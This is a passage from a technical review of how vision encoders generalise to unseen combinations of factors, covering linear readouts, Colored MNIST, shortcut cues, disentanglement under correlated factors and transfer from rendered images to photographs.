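On FunnySprites, the 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks as readouts on frozen encoders and tested them on unseen pairings:

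| Encoder | 25% of pairings seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| CLIP (large) | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |
| DINOv2 (large) | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |

With 93 percent of the pairings, ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80. So pretraining helps, but all the models still needed varied pairings for the readout. Schott and colleagues likewise found that older pretrained networks did not solve their shifted splits. The study also tested readouts built from two pairings per value, as in the proof. In every image set, the best model identified at least one factor with more than 90 percent accuracy, but no model was accurate on every factor. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation.

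Uselis and colleagues (2026) scored linear factorisation in a wider range of encoders, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, on dSprites, MPI3D photographs and a set of PUG animals. They modified the R² score by keeping only the directions that trained linear readouts use, since a pretrained encoder also represents much that the benchmark does not label. They then rescaled the representation to have equal variance in every direction, so that one dominant factor could not produce a high score alone. In one of their artificial examples, a representation with no information about one of its two factors scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

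The pretrained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baselines between 0.12 and 0.42. The ranges overlap because the baseline differs between image sets, but every model scored above the baseline for its own set. Scores in this range are more useful for comparing models on the same images than as absolute measures. The entangled encoder and the artificial example both show that such a score does not mean a model handles each factor half correctly.

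The vectors for different factors were also nearly perpendicular. Their average absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for parallel ones, was about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models and 0.32 in an untrained one.

Models with higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. In the main test, the readouts were trained on a random 10 percent of all combinations. The relationship held when that share ranged from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, though it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. An untrained network had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy.

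This supports the theory, but the test is easier than "unseen combinations" suggests. The PUG set has 68 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures, so each test image shares its animal and background with eight others. The chance that none of those eight is in the random tenth used for training is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. For more than half of the test images, then, the readouts have trained on the same animal against the same background. Leaving out whole animal-background pairings would be a stricter test. The correlation may also partly reflect general quality, since a better encoder could have both a higher R² and a higher accuracy. R² and accuracy are also not fully independent, because the trained readouts determine which directions enter R².

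### Readable factors in an untrained network

A successful linear readout is weaker evidence about an encoder than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear readout can recover almost any smooth factor from a network with enough random features. They therefore also predict the representation from the factors. Their reverse R² is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of the factors explains.

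In a simulation with two known factors, linear readouts recovered the factors almost perfectly from every 1,024-feature network tested. Reverse R² was only about 0.2 for an untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The untrained network's features contained the factors, but most of the variation in those features was unrelated to them.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv3 and CLIP, on drawings rendered in two visual styles. The encoders had more of the desired structure than a random network, but the factors were far from dominating their representations. They also tested two of the encoders on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, where a readout's success in recovering the factors was a poor predictor of how much of the variance the factors explained.

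Reverse R² is stricter than the measure Uselis and colleagues use, and sometimes too strict. It counts everything in the representation, so an encoder scores lower for describing texture or lighting that a benchmark does not label, even though it needs that information for photographs. Scores are also lower when a factor follows a curve, such as an angle stored as a sine and a cosine, whereas linear factorisation allows any vector for each value. For an evaluator, the most practical part of the method is the comparison with an untrained network, because if a readout does nearly as well on random features, its accuracy is little evidence of what pretraining contributed.

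### Pairings the encoder may have seen before

When an evaluator removes red squares from the training set of a network trained from scratch, the network has never processed one before the test. With a pretrained encoder, the removal affects only the readout's training, and the encoder may already have trained on thousands of red squares from the web. That would make this the easier kind of test described earlier. Few developers of pretrained models publish enough about their data for an evaluator to rule this out.

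Uselis and colleagues argue that the pretraining data is unlikely to contain the pairings in two image sets, the PUG animals and ImageNet-AO, which pairs nouns with unlikely adjectives. Both sets appeared after the CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations. The argument is reasonable for the original CLIP of 2021, but weaker for SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and DINOv3, which came out in 2025, after both image sets. It also doesn't apply to dSprites, which has been public since 2017 and consists of plain shapes.

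Searching the pretraining data gives a more direct answer where the data are public. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, did this for CLIP models trained on several known datasets. From two standard test sets of captioned photographs, they kept the photographs whose objects all occur in the pretraining data but never all together. The models had to place the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, among their top ten results.

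CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for images, and slightly worse when searching for captions. How often each object appeared in pretraining predicted success. For two objects with frequencies f₁ and f₂, the predictor is the geometric mean √(f₁f₂), which one rare object lowers a lot. An object seen 1,000,000 times and one seen 100 times have a geometric mean of 10,000, compared with an ordinary average of about 500,000. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

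Their test has weaknesses, though. They count an object as present only if the caption mentions it and an image tagger finds it, so two objects may have appeared together in many pictures whose captions named only one. In a photograph with three objects, any two of them may have appeared together before. A model can also often rank the right photograph in the top ten by recognising just one of its objects.

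*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) suggests the opposite. It groups pairs of concepts by how much more often they occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP and larger models built on it were clearly more accurate on pairs that occur together often. If the models had learned each concept independently, how often the concepts occurred together should have made little difference. The two papers use different tasks and kinds of pairs, so they do not settle how much prior exposure matters, but an evaluator cannot assume it is harmless.

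### Pretraining on a controlled mix

Instead of searching the pretraining data, researchers can choose it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models from scratch on mixes of photographs, sketches, clip art, paintings and other styles. The two factors were style and object class. They varied the training mix but always tested on the same held-out pairings, such as sketches of certain classes. Every training mix included photographs of every class.

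| Training mix | Accuracy on held-out sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other classes in the test's answer list | 19.2 |
| Photographs, plus sketches of classes outside the answer list | 27.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the answer list | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9 |
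| Five styles, including sketches of the held-out classes | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points, which agrees with the finding that variety matters. More surprisingly, adding sketches of some classes slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes sketched in the training data. The shortcut gives those classes the same kind of bonus that shapes 1 and 2 get on red images. When those classes are not in the answer list, the shortcut can't lower accuracy and the sketches help.

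The comparison supports this explanation but does not rule out others, because the harmless sketches came from a different collection, with its own drawing style and range of classes. An evaluator could test the shortcut more directly by removing the sketched classes from the same model's answer list. If accuracy on the held-out sketches rises sharply, the model had recognised them but scored the sketched classes higher.

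Variety did not help with every style. On Quickdraw, a collection of rapid doodles, a model trained on the full mix was 50.7 percent accurate for classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7 percent accurate for classes it had not. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were the cause, since half of them named the style. With neutral captions, the final representations of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on unseen classes was still only 0.7 percent. Inside the network, doodles shared fewer features and connections with other styles than those styles shared with one another. This suggests that the model processes doodles largely separately, so what it learns about dogs from photographs does not carry over to doodles of dogs. The evidence is only correlational, but it is a reason not to judge an encoder solely by how closely its final representations of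 different styles align.

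## What the tests show about causal generalisation

Researchers often describe controlled-factor tests in causal terms, saying that the evaluator intervenes on a nuisance factor and that a model that has learned what determines the answer should keep giving the same one. That description is fair, but a model can pass such a test without having learned which factor causes which, and in most of these image sets no factor causes another.

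### How selection creates a correlation

In the hearts and squares example, the renderer can draw all four pictures equally often, and the evaluator then removes the red squares. A causal graph of this process has an arrow from each cause to its effects. There is no arrow between colour and shape, but each has an arrow to the image, because the renderer uses both. Each also has an arrow to selection, because the evaluator looks at both to decide which pictures to keep.

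The correlation comes from selection alone. If p(y) is the renderer's distribution over factor values and s(y) is the probability that the evaluator keeps an image with values y, the training images follow

p_train(y) ∝ p(y) · s_train(y).

The test replaces s_train with a different rule, s_test, while p(y) and the rendering function g stay the same. In a recombination test, s_train is 0 for the held-out pairings. An evaluator can also set s_train to a small positive value for these pairings, making them rare instead of absent.

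A model's success after the rule changes is evidence that it does not depend on the correlation the old rule created.

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar graph in which the correlation comes from a confounder, a common cause of several factors. In one example, a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in some colours. This graph also has no arrows between factors, so changing one factor does not change the others.

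### Predicting well without knowing the causes

Three different processes could produce red hearts, blue hearts and blue squares in equal numbers, but they would give different results if someone made every object red at the start and discarded nothing.

| Process | Squares if every object is red |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape are independent, and someone removes the red squares | 1/2 |
| Colour influences shape: a third of objects are red and become hearts, and the blue ones become either shape equally often | 0 |
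| Shape influences colour: a third of objects are squares and turn blue, and the hearts turn either colour equally often | 1/3 |

A model that classifies colour and shape perfectly gets full marks under all three processes, even on red squares, so its score cannot show that it has identified which process made the pictures. To identify the process, a learner would need data from interventions or assumptions about the process.

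Stable predictions and causes are still linked. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues define an intervention as replacing one or more of the equations that generate the variables. They allow any intervention that leaves the target's average dependence on its direct causes unchanged and keeps the target's noise within limits. A predictor then stays optimal under all allowed interventions exactly when it uses only the target's direct causes. This identifies which inputs to use for one target, but not the causal relations among all the other variables. Arjovsky and colleagues think prediction rarely requires the full causal graph.

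### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also built Colored MNIST, a widely used test in which a correlation reverses. It starts from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25 percent of the labels flip.
3. Each image gets a colour, red for 1 or green for 0, that agrees with the resulting label 90 percent of the time in one training group, 80 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test group.

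Because of the flipped labels, a model that recognises every digit from its shape can reach only 75 percent accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 85 percent of the time across two training groups of equal size, so it predicts the training labels better than shape does.

Combining the two clues still gives shape little influence. In training, colour is right and shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125, while shape is right and colour wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Colour is therefore right in 65 percent of the cases where they conflict. The most accurate rule in training always follows colour and uses shape only to adjust its confidence. It scores 85 percent in training and 10 percent in the test.

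| Model | Training groups (%) | Test group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |

The network with standard training scored above 85 percent on its training groups, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. A network would get the same test score if it followed colour in about 89 percent of the cases where colour and shape conflict, and shape in the rest.

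*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) rules out memorisation by reducing each image to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. After the reversal, the standard learner is wrong 90 percent of the time. It is also confident in its mistakes, with a squared-error loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a model that never favours either class.

Invariant risk minimisation exploits the difference between the two training groups. For each group e, it adds the penalty

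‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖², evaluated at w = 1,

where Φ gives the model's score for an image, w rescales that score and R^e is the average loss in the group. The penalty is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the group's loss. A model that relies on colour cannot achieve this in both groups, because the group with 90 percent agreement calls for more confident scores than the one with 80 percent. A model that relies on shape can, since shape is right 75 percent of the time in each. The trained network came close to the grey-digit result but still did better in training than in the test, so it probably used colour a little.

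### When the correlation comes from selection

In Colored MNIST, the digit affects the label and the label affects the colour, so the dataset does not follow the selection graph. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version that does. It assigns colours at random, regardless of the digit, and then selects images so that colour agrees with the label 90, 80 and 10 percent of the time in the three groups, as in the original. The labels in this version have no noise.

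This changes what a failure means. In the original, training rewards a network for following colour. In the selection version, shape predicts every label and colour adds no further information, so a network that follows colour gets more training images wrong than one that follows shape. If a network still fails the test, the cause must be something else, such as too few images or a bias towards cues that are easy to learn. Recombination tests with exact labels resemble the selection version in this respect.

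*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, June 2026) adds rotation to the coloured-digit test. Its groups differ in the angle of the digits, in steps of 45 degrees, and in how often colour agrees with the label, from 100 percent down to 10 percent. The labels are still 25 percent noisy. In the test group, the digits are upright and colour agrees with the label half the time, so colour is uninformative instead of reversed. A model that follows colour scores about 50 percent, compared with 10 percent in the original test.

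In the tests, the number of training groups varied but the total number of images stayed fixed. The table compares the new method with CORAL, which pushes the representations from all groups towards the same overall statistics. The new method has several sub-networks and aligns representations only between the groups that each sub-network handles.

| Test accuracy (%) by number of training groups | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
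|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 50.84 | 50.79 | 68.45 | 71.96 | 69.38 |
| CORAL, strongest penalty | 50.79 | 50.79 | 59.95 | 64.89 | 59.78 |
| New method | 50.79 | 57.14 | 74.00 | 75.31 | 73.45 |

The top score is slightly above the 75 percent ceiling, which can happen because each label flips at random and a test group may have fewer flips than expected. The repeated score of 50.79 suggests that models trained on few groups all behaved the same way, either following colour every time or always predicting the same class.

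Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline with many groups to forcing too much agreement between them, and the steeper decline under a stronger penalty supports this. The earlier rise is harder to interpret. Colour agrees with the label only 55 percent of the time on average across the ten colour levels, so adding groups tends to weaken the colour shortcut as well as add new angles. The results also include no network with standard training, so they do not show whether aligning the groups helped.

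### Which cue a network picks

If two cues predict the labels equally well, the labels don't determine which one a network learns. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* to measure which cues networks favour. They added four colours to dSprites and trained networks on three classes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all matched the label. One class might contain only small red hearts within one range of angles. The cues conflict in the test images, so the class a network assigns to a small blue square shows which cue it follows.

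A network that follows one cue completely scores 100 percent for that cue and 33.3 percent for the others. All three types of network tested scored near 100 percent for colour. A small ResNet relied less heavily on colour and also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. The preferences varied little across ten random initialisations. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size.

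Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by each cue's complexity, which they estimate as the number of parameters a ResNet needs to learn the cue with under 1 percent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They combine this with an earlier theoretical argument that a random setting of a network's parameters is far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one.

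The ranking matches the order in which the ResNet favoured the factors, but the measure comes from the same kind of network, so this match partly restates that networks rely on what is easy for them to learn. The other two types of network favoured colour too, which is more informative. The ranking also depends on the chosen values. White, red, green and blue are very different colours, and four similar shades of red might have needed many more parameters.

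None of these networks made a mistake in training or in the test, because the labels did not show whether a class meant "red" or "small". *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) adds images that resolve this ambiguity. Its generator controls the position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture of a digit. For each of the 30 ordered pairs of factors, a network learns to predict the first factor while the second correlates with it. Each factor takes three values, so a pair has nine possible combinations.

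With only three combinations in training, each value of one factor always appears with the same value of the other. A ResNet-18 trained this way used position as a shortcut for every other factor and never used texture as one. Eulig and colleagues note that the accuracies for the two factors in a pair add up to about 1. Much of this follows from the design, because when the two factors conflict in an image, an answer can be right for at most one of them. The same was true when Uselis and colleagues trained on one pairing per value.

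Training the network on additional combinations improved its accuracy, as did letting a small share of the training images break the correlation. When the task was to predict size and the shortcut was hue, adding one, two and three combinations raised accuracy on the missing combinations from 1 percent to 19, 42 and 53 percent respectively. For predicting shape, also with hue as the shortcut, letting 5 percent of the training images break the correlation raised accuracy from 0 to 98 percent.

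The second kind of evidence looks far more effective, but it also makes the test easier. If the 5 percent is spread evenly, each of the six rare combinations has about 365 training images, so the test no longer contains unseen pairings. With the first kind, the training data may still not determine the right answer. By the earlier argument about separate blocks, linking three values of each factor takes at least five combinations, and adding one to the original three gives only four. Six combinations always link every value, so failures there are better evidence against the network, and they were still common. For texture, average accuracy remained below chance in every type of model, including a VAE and a FactorVAE.

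Eulig and colleagues also tested whether evidence about some values of a factor helps with others. Two shapes appeared in both red and green, while a third appeared only in blue. A network that learned from the first two that colour does not determine shape might then recognise the third in red. For most factors, results were no better than after training without such evidence. Results for lightness improved by 15 to 32 points but varied widely. This layout also consists of separate blocks, so even an additive representation would not determine where the missing images belong.

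### Disentangling correlated factors

Correlation is a problem for unlabelled training as well. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models, mostly on images in which two factors tended to rise together. The chance of a pair of values (c₁, c₂) was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ makes the correlation stronger.

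The table gives their score for how hard it is to separate two factors using the latents. The last column is the median for the uncorrelated pairs.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
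| MPI3D, the two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two sets. In the Shapes3D models with strong correlation, one latent typically changed size and angle together, and a second changed them in opposite directions. Disentanglement scores averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem, because the other factors remained well separated.

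Träuble and colleagues also proved why this happens in models that, like the VAE, assume independent latents. If the true factors correlate, no disentangled model of this kind can match the training distribution exactly. In the hearts and squares example, one of the three training pictures is red and another is a square, so a model with independent latents for colour and shape would generate red squares 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time, although training contains none. It would give the three real pictures probabilities of 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9 instead of 1/3 each. This lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.252 bits per picture, which is exactly the mutual information between colour and shape in those pictures.

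This is worse than the earlier impossibility result for unlabelled data, where the factors are independent and the disentangled model is one of many that fit equally well. When the factors are correlated, some entangled models fit better than the disentangled one, so better training can lead away from the disentangled model.

An entangled model may still handle new pairings of factor values. Träuble and colleagues found that the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI score out of 180 could reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination they treat as absent from training. (Their formula makes the most extreme pairing about 270,000 times rarer than a matched one but still possible, so training may have included a few examples.) The representations of unusual pairings extended the grid formed by those of familiar pairings. Montero and colleagues saw failures on missing combinations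 of shape and hue in the same image set, but size and angle are both ordered factors, which are easier to extrapolate smoothly.

Two remedies worked well. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression on the two entangled latents reduced the score for the strongest correlation from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect disentanglement at every strength of correlation. Such pairs show one factor changing while the other stays fixed, which is information the correlated images lack.

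### Why a guarantee can lapse in the test

Proofs that a method recovers the true factors usually concern models that fit the training distribution perfectly. Even when the proof is correct, its guarantee may not hold on a different test distribution.

Like the two rules for recognising a square, two encoders can agree on the three training pictures and differ only on the red square, so we cannot tell from the training images which encoder is correct. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly argue that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to succeed on images outside the range covered by the training groups. Guaranteeing success on new combinations requires an assumption that relates them to familiar ones, such as the restrictions on decoders that Brady and colleagues studied.

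Even when training includes every combination, a small average error can grow if the test uses the combinations in different proportions. If red squares make up 1 percent of the training images and the encoder misplaces half of them, this fault produces an error rate of 0.5 percent. If half the test images are red squares, the rate rises to 25 percent. An exact encoder would not have this problem, because it represents every image correctly however often the image appears.

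Forcing representations to be the same across groups does not solve the problem of missing combinations. If the groups are colours, the red group contains only hearts and the blue group contains hearts and squares. An encoder can match the two groups' representations only by representing hearts and squares alike. Comparing the groups separately for each shape avoids this, but there are no red squares to compare with the blue ones.

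In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that methods based on invariance often bring only marginal gains under combination shift. They propose learning image transformations that each change one factor, and requiring that any two give the same result in either order. A model could learn to turn blue hearts red, then apply the same change to blue squares and train on the results. This works only if the recolouring carries over from hearts to squares, which is itself a recombination problem.

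### The interventional robustness score

To measure how much a nuisance factor can disturb a representation, Suter and colleagues defined the interventional robustness score. For one latent z and one factor that it is supposed to represent, the evaluator:

1. fixes that factor at a value a and averages z over the other factors;
2. sets the other factors to each possible combination b, with a still fixed, and records the largest change from that average;
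3. averages these largest changes over all values of a;
4. divides by the largest deviation of z from its overall average when every factor can change, and subtracts the result from 1.

In symbols, the change in the second step is

|E[z | do(a)] − E[z | do(a, b)]|,

where "do" means that someone sets the factor instead of observing images that happen to have that value. A score of 1 means that the other factors never move the latent, and 0 means no robustness. The full definition also covers groups of latents and factors.

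For the hearts and squares, a latent equal to s scores 1 for shape. A latent equal to s + 0.5c moves by 0.5 when colour changes and by at most 1.5 overall, so it scores 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. A latent equal to c × s scores 0.

The score is sensitive to rare faults because it uses the largest change. For example, with equal numbers of hearts and squares in ten equally common hues, a shape latent might be −1 for hearts and 1 for squares, except that squares in one hue also get −1. This latent gives the correct shape in 95 percent of images. Its average for squares is 0.8, and the largest change from that average is 1.8. For hearts the change is 0, so the mean of the two largest changes is 0.9. The latent's average over all images is −0.1, and the largest deviation from it is 1.1. The score is therefore 1 − 0.9/1.1, or about 0.18.

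On dSprites, the β-TCVAE, a VAE variant that penalises dependence between latents, had the highest robustness score of five models (0.72) but the lowest disentanglement score based on feature importance (0.16). In another model, one latent ranked in the top 18 percent for feature importance but the bottom 4 percent for robustness. It tracked size closely, but position and orientation could still change its value considerably.

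On a complete grid, the evaluator can calculate the score by averaging, because observing a factor's value gives the same result as setting it. When factors are correlated, the two results can differ. In the three training pictures, a perfect shape latent averages −1 over the red pictures and 0 over the blue ones, although colour has no effect on it. Suter and colleagues correct for this by weighting each combination of the other factors by its frequency in the whole dataset. This correction needs examples of every combination, so it can't make up for the missing red squares.

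The calculation also assumes a graph in which no factor causes another. The score can therefore show whether changing colour disturbs a shape latent, but not whether colour influences shape in the world.

### Testing for causes between factors

The main objection to causal claims based on these benchmarks is that their factors do not cause one another. Träuble and colleagues list dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D as datasets whose factors are perfectly independent. In Shapes3D, for example, changing the floor hue never changes the object's size. The correct causal graph among the factors therefore has no arrows, and a method that always reported an empty graph would be right every time. Some factors in the robot-finger images are correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube, but this only rules out some combinations and does not make one factor a cause of another.

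Causal3DIdent, a 2021 dataset of rendered objects, addresses part of the objection. The object's class, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background hue are sampled independently, and the object's position, rotation and hue then depend on them. An evaluator can therefore test whether an encoder recovers factors that influence one another. But the dependence comes from how the values are sampled, and the renderer still accepts any combination. A single image looks the same whether or not its factors are causally related, so a learner has to infer which factors influence which from many images, with the same ambiguity as in the three processes for hearts and squares.

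*CausalVerse* (2025) uses more elaborate simulations, including physical systems, robots and traffic, in which the causal variables and relations are known. Many of its scenes are videos, which can help identify which variable is the cause, since a cause comes before its effect. However, one event can also precede another without causing it.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real optical apparatus to test causal representation learning, which tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. A camera photographs a coloured light through two rotating polarisers, filters whose relative angle determines how much light passes. The researchers set the light's colour and the polarisers' angles, so they know the true factors behind every photograph. They built the system to satisfy the core assumptions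 of causal representation learning.

Every method tested failed to recover the factors from the real photographs. Most also failed on data from a simpler synthetic process, so the complications of a real camera cannot fully explain the failures. Some methods also depended heavily on assumptions about how the factors combine to form an image, and those assumptions did not hold for the photographs.

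## Whether the results hold for photographs

Three things could carry over from rendered images to photographs. An encoder trained on renderings might also separate the factors in photographs. A method that outperforms others on renderings might also do so on photographs, after retraining. A cause of failure found with renderings, such as an unfamiliar background, might also cause failures with photographs. The experiments so far give more evidence that rankings of methods carry over than that encoders do.

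### Encoders trained on renderings

MPI3D allows a direct test because it contains photographs and two matching simulated copies. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, 90 on each version, using six VAE methods, five settings per method and three random seeds per setting. All images were 64 × 64 pixels. When tested on photographs, encoders trained on either simulation scored much lower on disentanglement than encoders trained on photographs. Scores varied too much between runs to support finer comparisons.

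A FactorVAE trained on the toy renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all. One trained on the realistic renderings nearly always got the background colour, the arm's position and the camera height right, but often drew the wrong object, probably because the object fills so few pixels. The realistic renderings look almost identical to the photographs, so visual similarity is a poor guide to whether an encoder will transfer.

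Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tested transfer across a larger difference between source and target images, using real photographs as the target. They trained 20 VAEs on each source dataset, using pairs of images that differed in one factor. They trained decision trees to predict each factor of the photographs, once from all the latents and once from the single latent that best captured the factor. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoders on the photographs for 50,000 steps, without labels, and repeated the test.

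One target was Coil-100, which shows 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. Dapueto and colleagues edited the photographs to add rotations within the image plane and changes of scale. The other target was 51 household objects from RGB-D Objects, filmed from several heights as they turned, with clutter and changing backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent for encoders trained on a coloured version of dSprites.

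| Target and factor | Guessing | All latents | All, fine-tuned | Best latent | Best, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coil-100, object | 1.0 | 23.3 | 44.2 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Coil-100, turntable angle | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Coil-100, rotation in the image | 5.6 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 11.5 | 13.4 |
| Coil-100, scale | 11.1 | 38.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 | 30.0 |
| RGB-D, object category | 2.0 | 86.4 | 88.9 | 36.7 | 38.3 |
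| RGB-D, camera elevation | 25.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| RGB-D, turntable angle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

(The guessing rates assume 18 rotations and 9 scales, as in the paper's results table. Its text gives the two numbers the other way round.)

After transfer to photographs, the representations kept much of the information about the factors but mostly no longer separated it into individual latents. Scale was the main exception, since one latent predicted it nearly as well as all of them together before fine-tuning. The disentanglement score D was only 0.10 on Coil-100 and 0.08 on RGB-D Objects before fine-tuning, compared with 0.43 for transfer from plain to coloured dSprites. Fine-tuning usually made the factors easier to predict but did little to separate them, and it lowered D slightly on RGB-D Objects.

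Classifiers could barely predict the turntable angle from the representations. For comparison, a classifier that could narrow the angle to within 30 degrees would be guessing among 13 of the 72 Coil-100 angles and would score about 8 percent. One likely reason for the poor result is that the source images contain no three-dimensional rotation. However, encoders trained on Shapes3D, where the viewing angle does vary, did no better.

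A readout could score 86.4 percent on object category without recognising categories, because the subset has only one object in each. It could instead recognise that object's colours, or its background if training and test frames come from the same video. Encoders trained on Coil-100 photographs scored 83.5 percent, so training on photographs gave no advantage. Running the same test with an untrained encoder would show how much the training on coloured shapes contributed.

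Predictions of colour are also less accurate on photographs, even though colour seems the easiest factor to transfer. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) trained a small network to predict hue from the features of a frozen vision model. The median error was 3.4 degrees on rendered shapes absent from training. On 120 regions cut from photographs, the error was 8.0 degrees for the 69 regions whose pixels had similar hues and 19.6 degrees for the rest.

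These errors probably have two sources. Photographs differ from renderings in light and texture, which can make the network's output less accurate. A region of a patterned shirt also has no single correct hue, so part of the larger error may come from the label. In a further test with 750 regions, the readout succeeded on 77 percent of regions whose hues were concentrated above a threshold and on 53 percent of those below it. The readout is therefore more likely to fail on regions below the threshold, but excluding them would discard many successes and leave some failures.

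### Choosing a method by its simulated score

Gondal and colleagues also tested whether simulation can help choose a method and its settings. They took the combination with the best disentanglement score in simulation and compared its result on photographs with that of a random combination. The chosen combination did better 72 percent of the time when they chose it with the realistic renderings and 78 percent of the time with the toy ones, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

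When there are many photographs but few labels, an evaluator can compare methods on renderings, where every factor is known, and then train the best one on unlabelled photographs.

The result may show only that simulation helps researchers avoid bad settings. Suppose half of the combinations fail on every version of the dataset and the other half are equally good. Any working combination would beat a random one 75 percent of the time (all comparisons with failing combinations and half the rest). A win rate in the seventies therefore doesn't show that researchers can use simulation to pick the best of several good methods. Even the best combination wouldn't win every time, because the random seed and the choice of score also affect the result, so the fair upper limit is the win rate of a combination chosen with labelled photographs.

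The six-point advantage of the toy renderings is also weak evidence that simpler images are better for choosing combinations. Each disentanglement score has only one top combination per simulation, so both percentages depend on a handful of them. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which more varied training images helped transfer to photographs more than greater realism did. But variety cannot explain the MPI3D result, because both simulations have the same factor values.

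The experiment ranked models by disentanglement, which does not reliably predict success on new pairings. It also used simulations of the same apparatus that appears in the photographs. So neither percentage shows that a ranking on dSprites would hold for photographs of streets or kitchens.

### Whether rankings of newer models agree

Recent studies have compared rankings for multimodal models, which take both images and text. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets a minimum standard for any synthetic benchmark. It need not reproduce the scores on real images, but it should put the models in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

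ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

*RealityBench* (2026) compared 22 models on synthetic frames and photographs of physical work. The correlation between synthetic and photographic scores was 0.68 for reading a tape measure, 0.79 for naming the visible side of a car and 0.63 for judging the severity of damage. *SYNCR* (2026) asks questions about several synthetic videos at once. Across 17 models, its scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with scores on two tasks that use real videos. These fell only to 0.78 and 0.87 after adjusting for model size. *SYNCR* notes that general skill at understanding video could produce such correlations even if the benchmark did not measure the particular skill it was designed to test.

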